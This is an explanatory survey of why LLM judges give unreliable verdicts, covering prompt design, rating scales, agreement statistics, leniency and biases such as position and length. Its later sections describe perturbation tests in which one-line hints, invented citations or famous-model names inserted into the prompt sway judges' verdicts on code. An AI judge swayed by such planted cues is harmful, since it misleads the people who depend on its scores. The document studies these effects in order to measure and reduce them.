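# What makes LLM judges unreliable: prompt design, bias, understanding, model choice and task complexity

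## What an LLM judge is and how its quality is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) prompted to grade text, usually text that another model wrote. The text being graded is called the candidate answer. The judge returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a preference for one answer over another. Developers use judges to compare models, fill leaderboards and produce training feedback, because a judge is much cheaper and faster than human raters. Judges also make mistakes, and how many they make and in which direction depends on how people set them up. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) note in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that researchers typically pick the prompt, the rating scale and the model by intuition.

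### One judgment from start to finish

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which of two chatbots had better answered a math problem. The problem was to find the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct answer is $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295.

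Their prompt was a template with blanks for the question and the two answers. In the fixed part, they told the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. They asked for a short explanation, then a single letter in double square brackets: A or B for the better assistant, or C for a tie. A program filled in the blanks and sent the text to GPT-4, which wrote a paragraph of explanation and ended with B. A parser, a small program that searches text for a set pattern, then picked out the bracketed letter. Only that letter counts towards the result, and the letters from many questions give a win rate.

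GPT-4's verdict here was wrong because neither chatbot had the right total. In its explanation, GPT-4 got all three subtotals right ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295, the figure in one of the answers it was grading. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the sum on its own, it correctly answered $280.

Errors can also enter after the model has finished writing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats the judge as a measurement pipeline made up of the choice of test items, the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the parser and the final tally. Changing any of these can change a score even when the candidate answers stay the same. In one of the paper's experiments, two judges debated each verdict, and the software recorded "A" whenever it could not parse a first-round reply, without logging the failure. Accuracy rose a great deal in some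 of the debates, but Yang, Hou and Yang could not tell how much of the rise came from debating.

### Three judging formats

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. In pointwise judging there is one candidate. The judge is given the bookstore question and "$295", and returns a verdict such as "incorrect" or a score such as 2 out of 10. In pairwise judging the judge is given two candidates, "$115" and "$295", and picks one or declares a tie. A tie would be sensible here because both answers are wrong. Reference-based judging adds a known good answer to either format. With "$280" in the prompt, the judge only has to compare figures instead of doing the sum.

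Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise judging, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 6 models takes 15 pairs per question and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Pointwise judging avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences between answers and to give less stable results when the judge model changes. Reference-based judging needs someone to supply a reference answer, and for a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" no single reference covers the range of good replies.

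### Why evaluators turned to judges

Older automatic measures have the same problem with references, but worse. BLEU and ROUGE, the two best known, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. If the reference is "the meeting is off", the correct reply "they cancelled it" shares no words with it, while the wrong reply "the meeting is on" shares three out of four. Exact matching of short factual answers fails in a similar way because, as Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Judging the Judges*, chat models tend to put a correct fact inside a longer sentence.

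People handle paraphrase well, but they are slow and expensive. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 or 15 people rate each of 1,200 short sentences for sentiment and toxicity to get dependable ratings. This took about 15,000 ratings, at roughly £10 an hour.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, traced how evaluation changed across 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. About 95% of papers still use automatic metrics of some kind, and the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE remain among the main ones. So judges have replaced some human evaluation but are mostly used alongside the older metrics. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human judgments.

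### MT-Bench and the 85% figure

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges comes from a study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The team showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

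When both raters picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. Many of the pairs were also easy, so the overall figures overstate how often GPT-4 agrees with humans on close ones. Agreement was about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality, which is usually when people want a judge, and approached 100% when one was far better.

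The same paper identified most of the faults that later research has studied. Judges favoured longer answers and answers in certain positions, and they graded mathematics badly even when they could solve the problems themselves. Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favour their own answers, but had too little data to tell.

### Accuracy, kappa, leniency and flip rate

Accuracy is the share of an LLM judge's verdicts that are correct. When no fact determines the right verdict, as with most MT-Bench questions, the judge's verdicts are compared with human labels (people's verdicts on the same items), and the share that match is called raw agreement.

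Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two raters will then often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each accepted answers at its usual rate but chose them at random. Suppose a judge and a human agree on 90% of answers, and each accepts 85% of them. By chance, both would accept 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the answers and both would reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so chance agreement is 74.5%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each accepted half the answers instead, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with this human 85% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

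Real pairs of judges show the same effect. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that two judges grading how well AI agents call software tools agreed 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. Both figures are almost the same as in the worked example. By convention, that kappa barely counts as "substantial", while 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate". Two judges in *ContextAdapt* (2026) agreed slightly more often, at 90.8%, but their kappa was only 0.453. This implies chance agreement of about 83%, as expected if each judge accepted roughly nine answers in ten.

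Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reran MT-Bench with 21 judges and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. With three equally likely labels, chance agreement would be one third, and raw agreement of 85% would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their percentages leave out and their kappas appear to include.

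Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for agreement by luck, and it can handle more than two raters and ordered scales. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to a similar measure, Scott's pi, because of theoretical objections to kappa. They found that Scott's pi separated good judges from poor ones much better than raw agreement did. In their data, a judge could agree with people on more than 90% of individual answers and still give a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human score.

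That can happen because mistakes may all point the same way. Leniency, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it, is the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. Take two judges that each make 20 errors on 600 answers, of which 300 are in fact correct:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 96.7% |
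| Leniency | 90% | 10% |
| Score reported (true score 50%) | 52.7% | 47.3% |

The two judges are equally accurate, but they would give the same model scores more than five points apart. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw this pattern in practice when ten models judged 600 answers to very hard exam questions with the reference answer in view. Average accuracy was 96.5%. On the 124 items where nearly all judge set-ups agreed, all the errors of three OpenAI models were wrongful rejections (leniency 0%), and all those of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash were wrongful acceptances (100%). These leniency figures are tentative because a typical set-up can have made at most about 12 errors on those items, and the researchers treated the majority verdict of the judges themselves as correct.

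Flip rate, which applies only to pairwise judging, is the share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap places. It is easy to measure because it requires no human labels. But a low flip rate doesn't on its own show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always prefers the worse answer has a flip rate of zero.

### Random and systematic error

A judge may accept a borderline answer on one run and reject it on the next. Random errors like these have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out over many items. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, which skew results in one direction.

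Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the judge will on average report 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. With 100 test items the margin of error around that figure is about ten points either way, wide enough to just about take in the truth. With 10,000 items it shrinks to about one point, and the evaluator is now confident of a wrong number. More items pin down the average verdict of this judge more exactly, and that average was never the quantity anyone wanted. The direction of the error also depends on the model under test: this particular judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. (If human labels reveal the two acceptance rates, an evaluator can correct for them.)

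Repeating the judgment, like adding items, does not remove a judge's bias. In a study of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that fixed differences in severity between judges accounted for about twice as much variance in scores as differences between runs of the same judge. Averaging the runs would remove only the smaller, run-to-run part. A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still biased. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest run-to-run reliability of any judge (0.992 out of 1), but it changed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped places.

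Systematic error does less harm when the aim is only to rank models, because a judge that is equally strict with all of them still puts them in the right order. Thakur and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model and a mediocre judge of individual answers, ranked nine models almost exactly as people did. But judges are often not equally strict, because they may be easier on one model's style than on another's. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the worse one rank higher.

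Five factors largely determine how many errors a judge makes and in which direction: the wording of the prompt, irrelevant features of the answers (their order, length, style or authorship), whether the judge understands the question, which model does the judging, and how complex the task is. These factors interact, so the result of testing one with the others held fixed may not apply to a different set-up. For example, a reference answer in the prompt helps most when the judge could not have solved the question itself, and the order of two answers can matter most when they are close in quality. The best model can also depend on the prompt. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked ten judges on rating sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 came in the top three on a seven-point scale but between eighth and tenth on a scale from 0 to 100.

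## How prompt wording, criteria and rating scales change verdicts

### The parts of a judging prompt

A judging prompt usually contains a task instruction ("decide whether the response is correct"), one or more criteria, a rating scale and an output format that a parser can read. Many prompts also include worked examples or a request to explain the verdict before giving it. Changing any of these may change the verdict, even if the candidate answer stays the same.

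An LLM judge might be given an answer to a physics problem that reaches the correct result but has a small mistake in the working. A judge told to check the final answer should accept it, while a judge also told to check the reasoning should reject it. Both verdicts are right because the instructions differ. If the criterion is clarity, the mistake may not matter. The answer would probably get the middle score on a three-point scale, but on a scale of 0 to 100 the judge can deduct just five points. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is more likely to notice the mistake.

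Examples in a grading prompt can shift scores in unintended ways. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began their study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, after they added one example of a 4-point response to a prompt for grading a financial assistant and the scores of other, unrelated responses changed.

The output format also matters because some models don't follow it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked small open models to compare pieces of code and end with a verdict in a set form. A model specialised in code did so on about 99% of inputs. A general-purpose model from the same family did so on only about 44%, and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. The evaluator then has to decide how to handle the responses without a verdict in the required form.

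### Longer prompts and stricter judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied several of these parts across base, short and long prompts. The base prompts are very brief. For sentiment, the base prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 7, defines 1, 4 and 7, and specifies the output as JSON, a machine-readable format. The short prompts add fuller instructions and three or four examples. The long prompts also explain the possible verdicts or scores, list principles, give a step-by-step procedure and include more examples (14 in the prompt for grading answers).

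In the first of two tasks, ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Each model used every combination of three prompts and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimals, and 0 to 100), making 120 judge set-ups for each quality. The researchers converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale that their human raters had used, then compared it with the average human rating.

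The second task was the exam grading described earlier, in which the same models could see the correct answers. The 600 answers they graded came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection that covers many academic fields. Each judge returned only "correct" or "incorrect". Combining the judges with three prompts and two reasoning-effort settings made 60 set-ups.

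Prompt detail hardly moved the mean accuracy of 96.5%. The kind of error changed a great deal, though. The researchers give the number of errors and the leniency for each prompt, and multiplying the two gives the approximate split:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Errors in 12,000 verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 406 | 330 | 76 |
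| Short | 96.8% | 73.3% | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 475 | 249 | 226 |

Leniency fell mostly because judges rejected more correct answers. Wrong rejections tripled between the base prompt and the long prompt, adding about 150 errors, while judges caught about 81 more wrong answers. If only the wrong acceptances had changed, leniency would still have been about 77%.

The judge made the most errors with the long prompt, but its verdicts gave the most accurate estimate of Gemini's overall score. With the base prompt, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by 254, which inflated Gemini's score by about 2.1 percentage points. With the long prompt, the two kinds of error nearly canceled out, and the inflation was about 0.2 points. The long prompt is therefore better for calculating average scores for a leaderboard, but worse for filtering training data, where the individual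 verdicts need to be correct.

These results depend on the "correct" labels, which came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 set-ups agreed on an answer, the researchers used the majority verdict as the label. They resolved the other 47 answers by hand. Two thirds of the set-ups used the base or short prompt, so when long-prompt judges disagreed with the rest, they were usually marked wrong. The long prompt's extra rejections are concentrated in these cases. On the 124 answers where agreement was high but not complete, wrong rejections rose from about 14 with the base prompt to about 139 with the long one.

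Some of those rejections may not be mistakes, because the long prompt tells the judge to reject a response with unsound reasoning even if the final answer matches, and to fail the whole response for one critical error. Nine of the ten models became less lenient, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra together produced about two thirds of the additional rejections.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts. This seems reasonable for grading short answers against a known answer, since the task is close to matching and extra instructions mostly add new reasons to reject an answer. It is worse advice for the more subjective tasks below.

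### Criteria, reference answers and written reasoning

A long prompt has many parts, so it is hard to know which of them affect the judge's scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested this by removing parts of a detailed prompt. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B (both released in 2024), scored responses from 1 to 5 on BiGGen-Bench, a test set with nine kinds of task and hand-written criteria. The full prompt included those criteria, a description of each score and a reference answer worth 5. The researchers measured the correlation between each judge's scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

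| In the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

For both models, removing the criteria did more damage than removing the reference answer. Removing both did more damage than the two separate losses combined. This is probably because the criteria and the reference answer can partly replace each other, since a good reference answer shows by example what the criteria describe.

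This barely showed in the judges' repeatability. Over five runs, GPT-4o's scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 with neither part, so an evaluator who only checked repeatability would have thought the shorter prompt was fine.

Asking for written reasoning before the score helped only when the prompt gave the judge little guidance. Without criteria or a reference answer, reasoning raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings from 0.422 to 0.487. When the prompt included both, the correlation was almost the same with reasoning (0.666) as without it (0.664). This may not hold for current judges, many of which reason before replying even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

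Yamauchi and colleagues also compared ways to pick the judge's score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, and evaluators often choose it because scores that barely vary between runs look more reliable. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so a judge that gives 4 and 5 similar probabilities will sometimes output one and sometimes the other. With the full prompt, the mean of five sampled GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores, compared with 0.647 for a majority vote over the same samples and 0.635 for greedy decoding. The researchers suggest that the mean does better than the vote because it can be 4.5, while a vote has to settle on 4 or 5. Averaging five samples takes five calls to the model instead of one.

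### The scale with a misleading zero

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found one case in which the choice of scale did more harm than a missing criterion. When judges rated toxicity from −3 to 3, their average ratings were 0.31 points too high after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. On the other three scales, the average size of the bias was between 0.10 and 0.13 points. In the worst case, changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points.

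The researchers attribute the bias to zero looking "neutral" on a centred scale, when it is the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. On conversion, −3 becomes 1, which the human raters' instructions define as "not at all toxic", and 0 becomes 4, "moderately toxic". A judge that gives an ordinary sentence a 0 to mark it as unremarkable has therefore rated it moderately toxic. A small share of such scores would be enough to produce the observed bias. If a judge gave 0 instead of −3 to one sentence in ten, its average would rise by 0.3 points.

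Sentiment is a good comparison because a neutral sentence belongs in the middle of a sentiment scale. The average bias for sentiment was 0.08 points on both the −3 to 3 scale and the 1 to 7 scale.

More detailed prompts reduced the problem by explaining what the numbers meant. Across all four scales, the average toxicity bias fell from 0.21 points with the base prompt to 0.12 with the long one. Without the centred scale, it was 0.14 with the base prompt, 0.10 with the short one and 0.11 with the long one. This suggests that much of the long prompt's apparent benefit came from correcting for a badly chosen scale, and that a few examples accounted for the rest. For sentiment, prompt detail made almost no difference.

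### Coarse and fine scales

In the same study, judges' scores were slightly closer to the human average on finer scales. The average distance was 0.51 points on the 1-to-7 scale, 0.44 on 0 to 1 and 0.43 on 0 to 100. Rounding probably explains some of this gain. The average of ten people's ratings is usually not a whole number, so a judge limited to whole numbers would miss it by about a quarter of a point on average, even if it always chose the closest one.

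Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks covering topics such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality. The models and students agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale.

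They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is stricter than ordinary correlation because it also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than the other. Suppose people give five answers the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.83 because the judge always scores one point higher.

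The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge using 0 to 5 could answer 3.7. They therefore tested the range of the numbers, not how finely a judge could divide them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed both, since their 1-to-7 judges had to answer in whole numbers. The human ratings were also collected differently. The students rated every item on all three scales, so a change in agreement could come from the students as much as from the models, whereas the sentiment and toxicity raters used only 1 to 7. Neither study shows that whole numbers from 0 to 5 are best, though most people would conclude that from the headline.

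The best scale also varied by benchmark, with MT-Bench among the exceptions to the 0-to-5 result. A judge's scores on different scales did not always match, even after conversion to a common range. They matched well for toxicity and sentence similarity, but much less well for MT-Bench and summary quality, especially with weaker judges. So an average of 8 out of 10 in one paper and 4 out of 5 in another may not describe equally good answers.

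### Rubric order, score labels and reference scores

A rubric normally lists its levels from 1 to 5. Listing them from 5 to 1, or labelling them E to A or i to v, doesn't change what they mean. Li, Dou and colleagues made these changes with five judge models and counted how many scores differed from those given with the usual rubric. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. This removes most of the variation between runs but not always all of it, so a few of the score differences may be noise.

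GPT-4o was among the steadiest judges, but between 16% and 28% of its scores still changed, depending on the alteration and the benchmark. For the small model Qwen3-8B, between 28% and 46% of scores changed. Most changes were by a single point.

Agreement with human scores changed far less. On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the usual rubric and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the altered ones, so the new scores must have been about as good overall as the ones they replaced. Presumably many answers are close to the boundary between two levels, and a trivial change is enough to move them from one to the other. A single score therefore deserves little trust, even when the average over thousands of answers is fairly steady.

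Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional rubrics, such as descending order or letter grades, because these sometimes raised the correlation. The evidence is thin, because the gains were mostly a few hundredths and a change that helped one model often hurt another. Roman numerals, for example, helped GPT-4o in most cases but generally hurt DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models. The researchers also warn against shuffling the levels at random, yet the shuffled rubric gave GPT-4o its best result on BiGGen-Bench.

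The team also generated weaker reference answers worth 1 to 4 points and told the judge each one's score. Several judges then tended to give the candidate answer a similar score, as if the number were a hint about the right verdict. A reference answer with full marks did not have this effect. On BiGGen-Bench, it changed more scores than any rubric alteration did for four of the five judges (46% of GPT-4o's), but the resulting scores were consistently among the closest to the human ones. A large change in verdicts is therefore not a bad sign in itself, since here it came from adding real information to the prompt.

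### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge may give two answers a 4 each, then prefer one when it compares them directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often scores and direct comparisons conflict, using about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. They counted a conflict when the two methods favoured different answers or when only one method produced a tie. GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted on 28% of pairs and Llama 3.1 70B's on 23%.

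The researchers blame much of this on information that a five-point scale throws away. Suppose the judge's probabilities for X are 60% for a score of 4 and 40% for a 5, while for Y they are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3. The most probable score is 4 in both cases, so the answers tie, although the judge plainly rates X higher. TrustJudge uses the expected score instead:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

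P(s) is the judge's probability for score s, adjusted so that the probabilities add up to 1. X gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 and Y gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. TrustJudge also has the judge score on a 100-point scale and converts the score back. The mean of several sampled scores, which worked best for Yamauchi and colleagues, is a rough estimate of the same weighted average.

Comparisons can also contradict one another, as when a judge rates X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but prefers X to Z. Many such cases come from recording a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order in which the two answers are shown, as Zheng and colleagues did. This records no preference even when the judge strongly favors one answer in one order and only weakly favors the other answer in the reverse order. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities from the two orders. If the judge gives X a 70% chance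 of being better in one order and 40% in the other, with the rest going to Y, the totals are 110 to 90 and X wins.

With both changes, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. Most of GPT-4o's contradictions were therefore not caused by the coarse scale or the discarded probabilities. One possible cause is that a side-by-side comparison reveals differences that a judge would miss when scoring each answer alone. Contradictions among comparisons fell much further, with the share of four-answer sets containing at least one dropping from 12% to 3% for GPT-4o.

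Wang and colleagues also report that TrustJudge's comparisons matched the human-checked ones more often, rising from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. Some of that gain may come from how agreement was measured. A tie counted as wrong whenever the reference verdict had a winner, so even breaking ties at random would improve the score on those pairs. TrustJudge also needs the model's probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

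### Whether judges follow their rubrics

The experiments so far assume that a judge bases its verdict on the criteria it is given. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judges rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and then gave an overall verdict.

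If the overall verdict follows from the five ratings, a formula should be able to reproduce it. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the ratings, and also a more flexible version with squares and products. They then measured how much of the variation in the verdicts the better formula missed:

| Judge | Variation not explained by its own ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
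| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not faithfully apply the rubric. That is probably true of the judges at the bottom of the table, but the percentages exaggerate the problem. The prompt told the judge to weigh each criterion according to the subject. A judge that did so would give correctness heavy weight for a coding question and style heavy weight for a wedding speech, so no single formula with fixed weights could reproduce its verdicts. The unexplained share includes this legitimate variation as well as any failure to follow the rubric. Fitting a separate formula for each type of question would be more informative.

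The judges' ratings on different criteria were also nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Either the judges scored every criterion from a general impression of the answer, or the better answers really were better on every criterion. Telling these explanations apart would require answers written to be good on one criterion and bad on another, such as correct but rambling ones. Until then, evaluators should be wary of presenting scores on five such criteria as five separate findings.

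Rating the criteria one at a time instead of all together greatly changed the raw scores but not the ranking of the models. Changes to rubric order and labels similarly affected individual scores more than overall results.

### Hints that change verdicts on the same code

Zhao and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that wording can override content. They used CodeJudgeBench, a set of 5,352 pairs of code samples or software tests, with one right and one wrong in each pair. The judge had to write its own solution first, compare both candidates with it and pick the better one. The researchers then added a one-line note about each candidate to the prompt, without changing the candidates. One note described the first as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as the original draft. Other notes said that the first had a confident tone, was a detailed response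 or was written by a famous model.

The hint always concerned the first candidate, and the researchers ran each pair in both orders. These are the accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, when it judged programs:

| Hint about the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% |
| A refined revision | 87% | 17% |
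| Has a confident tone | 93% | 8% |
| Is long and detailed | 30% | 72% |

With the hint about tone, the judge picked the first program 93% of the time when it was correct and 92% of the time when it was wrong, so its verdict barely depended on whether the code was correct. The hint about length instead made the judge less likely to pick the first program.

Without hints, this judge was barely more accurate than a coin toss, which may be why the hints swayed it so easily. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B was more accurate and was swayed less, although it often failed to return a verdict. Calling the first program a refined revision raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 68% to 77% when that program was correct, and lowered it from 75% to 65% when it was not. Averaged over both orders, accuracy stayed at about 71%, so the hint shifted errors from one order to the other without reducing them overall.

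The researchers also tested a stronger GPT model, but to save money they did so only with the correct candidate first. Its accuracy on programs rose from 80% to 89% with the "refined revision" hint. This is weak evidence of better judging, because a stronger preference for the first candidate would also raise accuracy. Falls in accuracy are easier to interpret, and one shows that the stronger model was also open to influence. When it had to pick the correct software test, naming a well-known model as the author of the correct one cut accuracy from 77% to 63%, a change in a direction few people would have predicted.

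A judge that reads the word "refined" may rate a program higher only because revisions are usually better than first drafts. That expectation is reasonable, but an evaluator who asks whether a revision helped needs a verdict based on the code. This matters in practice because automated coding systems often pass drafts, revisions and model names straight to a judge that picks the version to keep.

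### Controls for prompt effects

Stating the criteria is the best-supported way to make an LLM judge more reliable, and it takes few words. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues) compared three prompts on 34 criteria from eight datasets, using models that are now old. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, another added the name of the criterion (such as "logicality"), and the third also defined the criterion and described every score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full rubric. A strong model apparently understands a term like "logicality" well enough without a definition.

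Describing the score levels helped more with small models and unusual criteria. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation rose from 0.294 with the criterion's name alone to 0.352 with the full rubric, though for Phi-3 Medium it fell from 0.367 to 0.334. On a dataset of short stories with its own criteria, the average correlation across models rose from 0.273 to 0.340. Describing only the two ends of the scale may be enough, which saves work and avoids having to invent a difference between a 3 and a 4. When Yamauchi and colleagues described only scores 1 and 5, the judges agreed with people at least as well as with all five descriptions.

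If the evaluator already knows of a bias, the criteria can address it directly. Yamauchi and colleagues tried this on EvalBiasBench, a set of answers designed to mislead judges, with criteria meant to lower the scores of the misleading ones. GPT-4o's consistency between runs rose slightly, from 0.839 without these criteria to 0.865 with them. Leaving hints about authorship or revision history out of the prompt is simpler than telling the judge to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues included an "impartial judge" instruction in every prompt, but the hints still influenced the verdicts.

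Another option is to write several versions of the prompt and average the results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged judges that used three different scales, while holding the model and prompt detail fixed, and the toxicity bias fell by 25%. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the reduction was only 5%, so averaging mostly protected against having picked that bad scale. Averaging cannot remove an error that every version shares, such as a missing criterion.

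The differences between versions are worth reporting even when the versions are not worth averaging. Two toxicity set-ups picked at random gave average ratings 0.22 points apart on the seven-point scale, and the two furthest apart differed by 1.08 points. Based on the error counts in the exam task, a model with a true score of 50% would have scored about 52.1% with the base prompt, 51.5% with the short one and 50.2% with the long one. A one-point lead means little if the two models were judged with different prompts. If they were judged with the same prompt, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with the other versions to check whether the lead remains.

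## Sensitivity to order, length and style

### Changing one feature at a time

An LLM judge's verdict can reasonably change when a new prompt changes the task, but it should not depend on features such as the order of the answers, their length or their use of bullet points. Researchers test whether it does by changing one of these features, keeping the quality of the answers the same, and counting how many verdicts change. This method, called perturbation testing, needs no human labels because whichever answer was better before the change should still be better after it.

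Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated the method in a framework called CALM. In one of their examples, two assistants both correctly calculate that the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1) is 11, but assistant A explains it better. To test the effect of length, another model rewrites B's answer with more words and no new information. To test the effect of authority, it adds a reference to an invented textbook. A judge that preferred A before should prefer A in both cases. CALM covers twelve types of bias:

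| Bias type | What the researchers change or compare |
|---|---|
| Position | The two answers swap places |
| Verbosity | One answer gets longer without new content |
| Authority | One answer gains an invented citation |
| Sentiment | One answer takes on an emotional tone |
| Fallacy oversight | One answer's reasoning contains a logical error |
| Compassion fade | Names of well-known models replace anonymous labels |
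| Bandwagon | The prompt adds that 90% of people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | The prompt adds an irrelevant fact about one answer's author |
| Diversity | The prompt assigns one answer's author to a social group |
| Refinement awareness | The prompt reveals that an answer is a revision |
| Chain of thought | The prompt asks the judge to solve the question first |
| Self-enhancement | The judge's score for its own answer, against other models' scores for it |

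Fallacy oversight and chain of thought don't fit the list well, because a logical error is a real flaw and solving the question first is a sensible way to judge.

For most types, Ye and colleagues report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. They compare it with a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge runs again on the original prompt. This comparison is needed because their judges, six models from 2024 or earlier, ran with some randomness. GPT-4 Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added to an answer and 85.6% when nothing changed, so the citation had almost no effect. The citation had a large effect on ChatGPT, which kept 66.2% of its verdicts with it and 90.6% without it.

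It is hard to lengthen an answer without changing its quality. The longer answer in CALM's example also contains phrases like "ya know?", so a judge might mark it down for its tone. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) makes smaller edits, adding only a few explanatory or transitional phrases.

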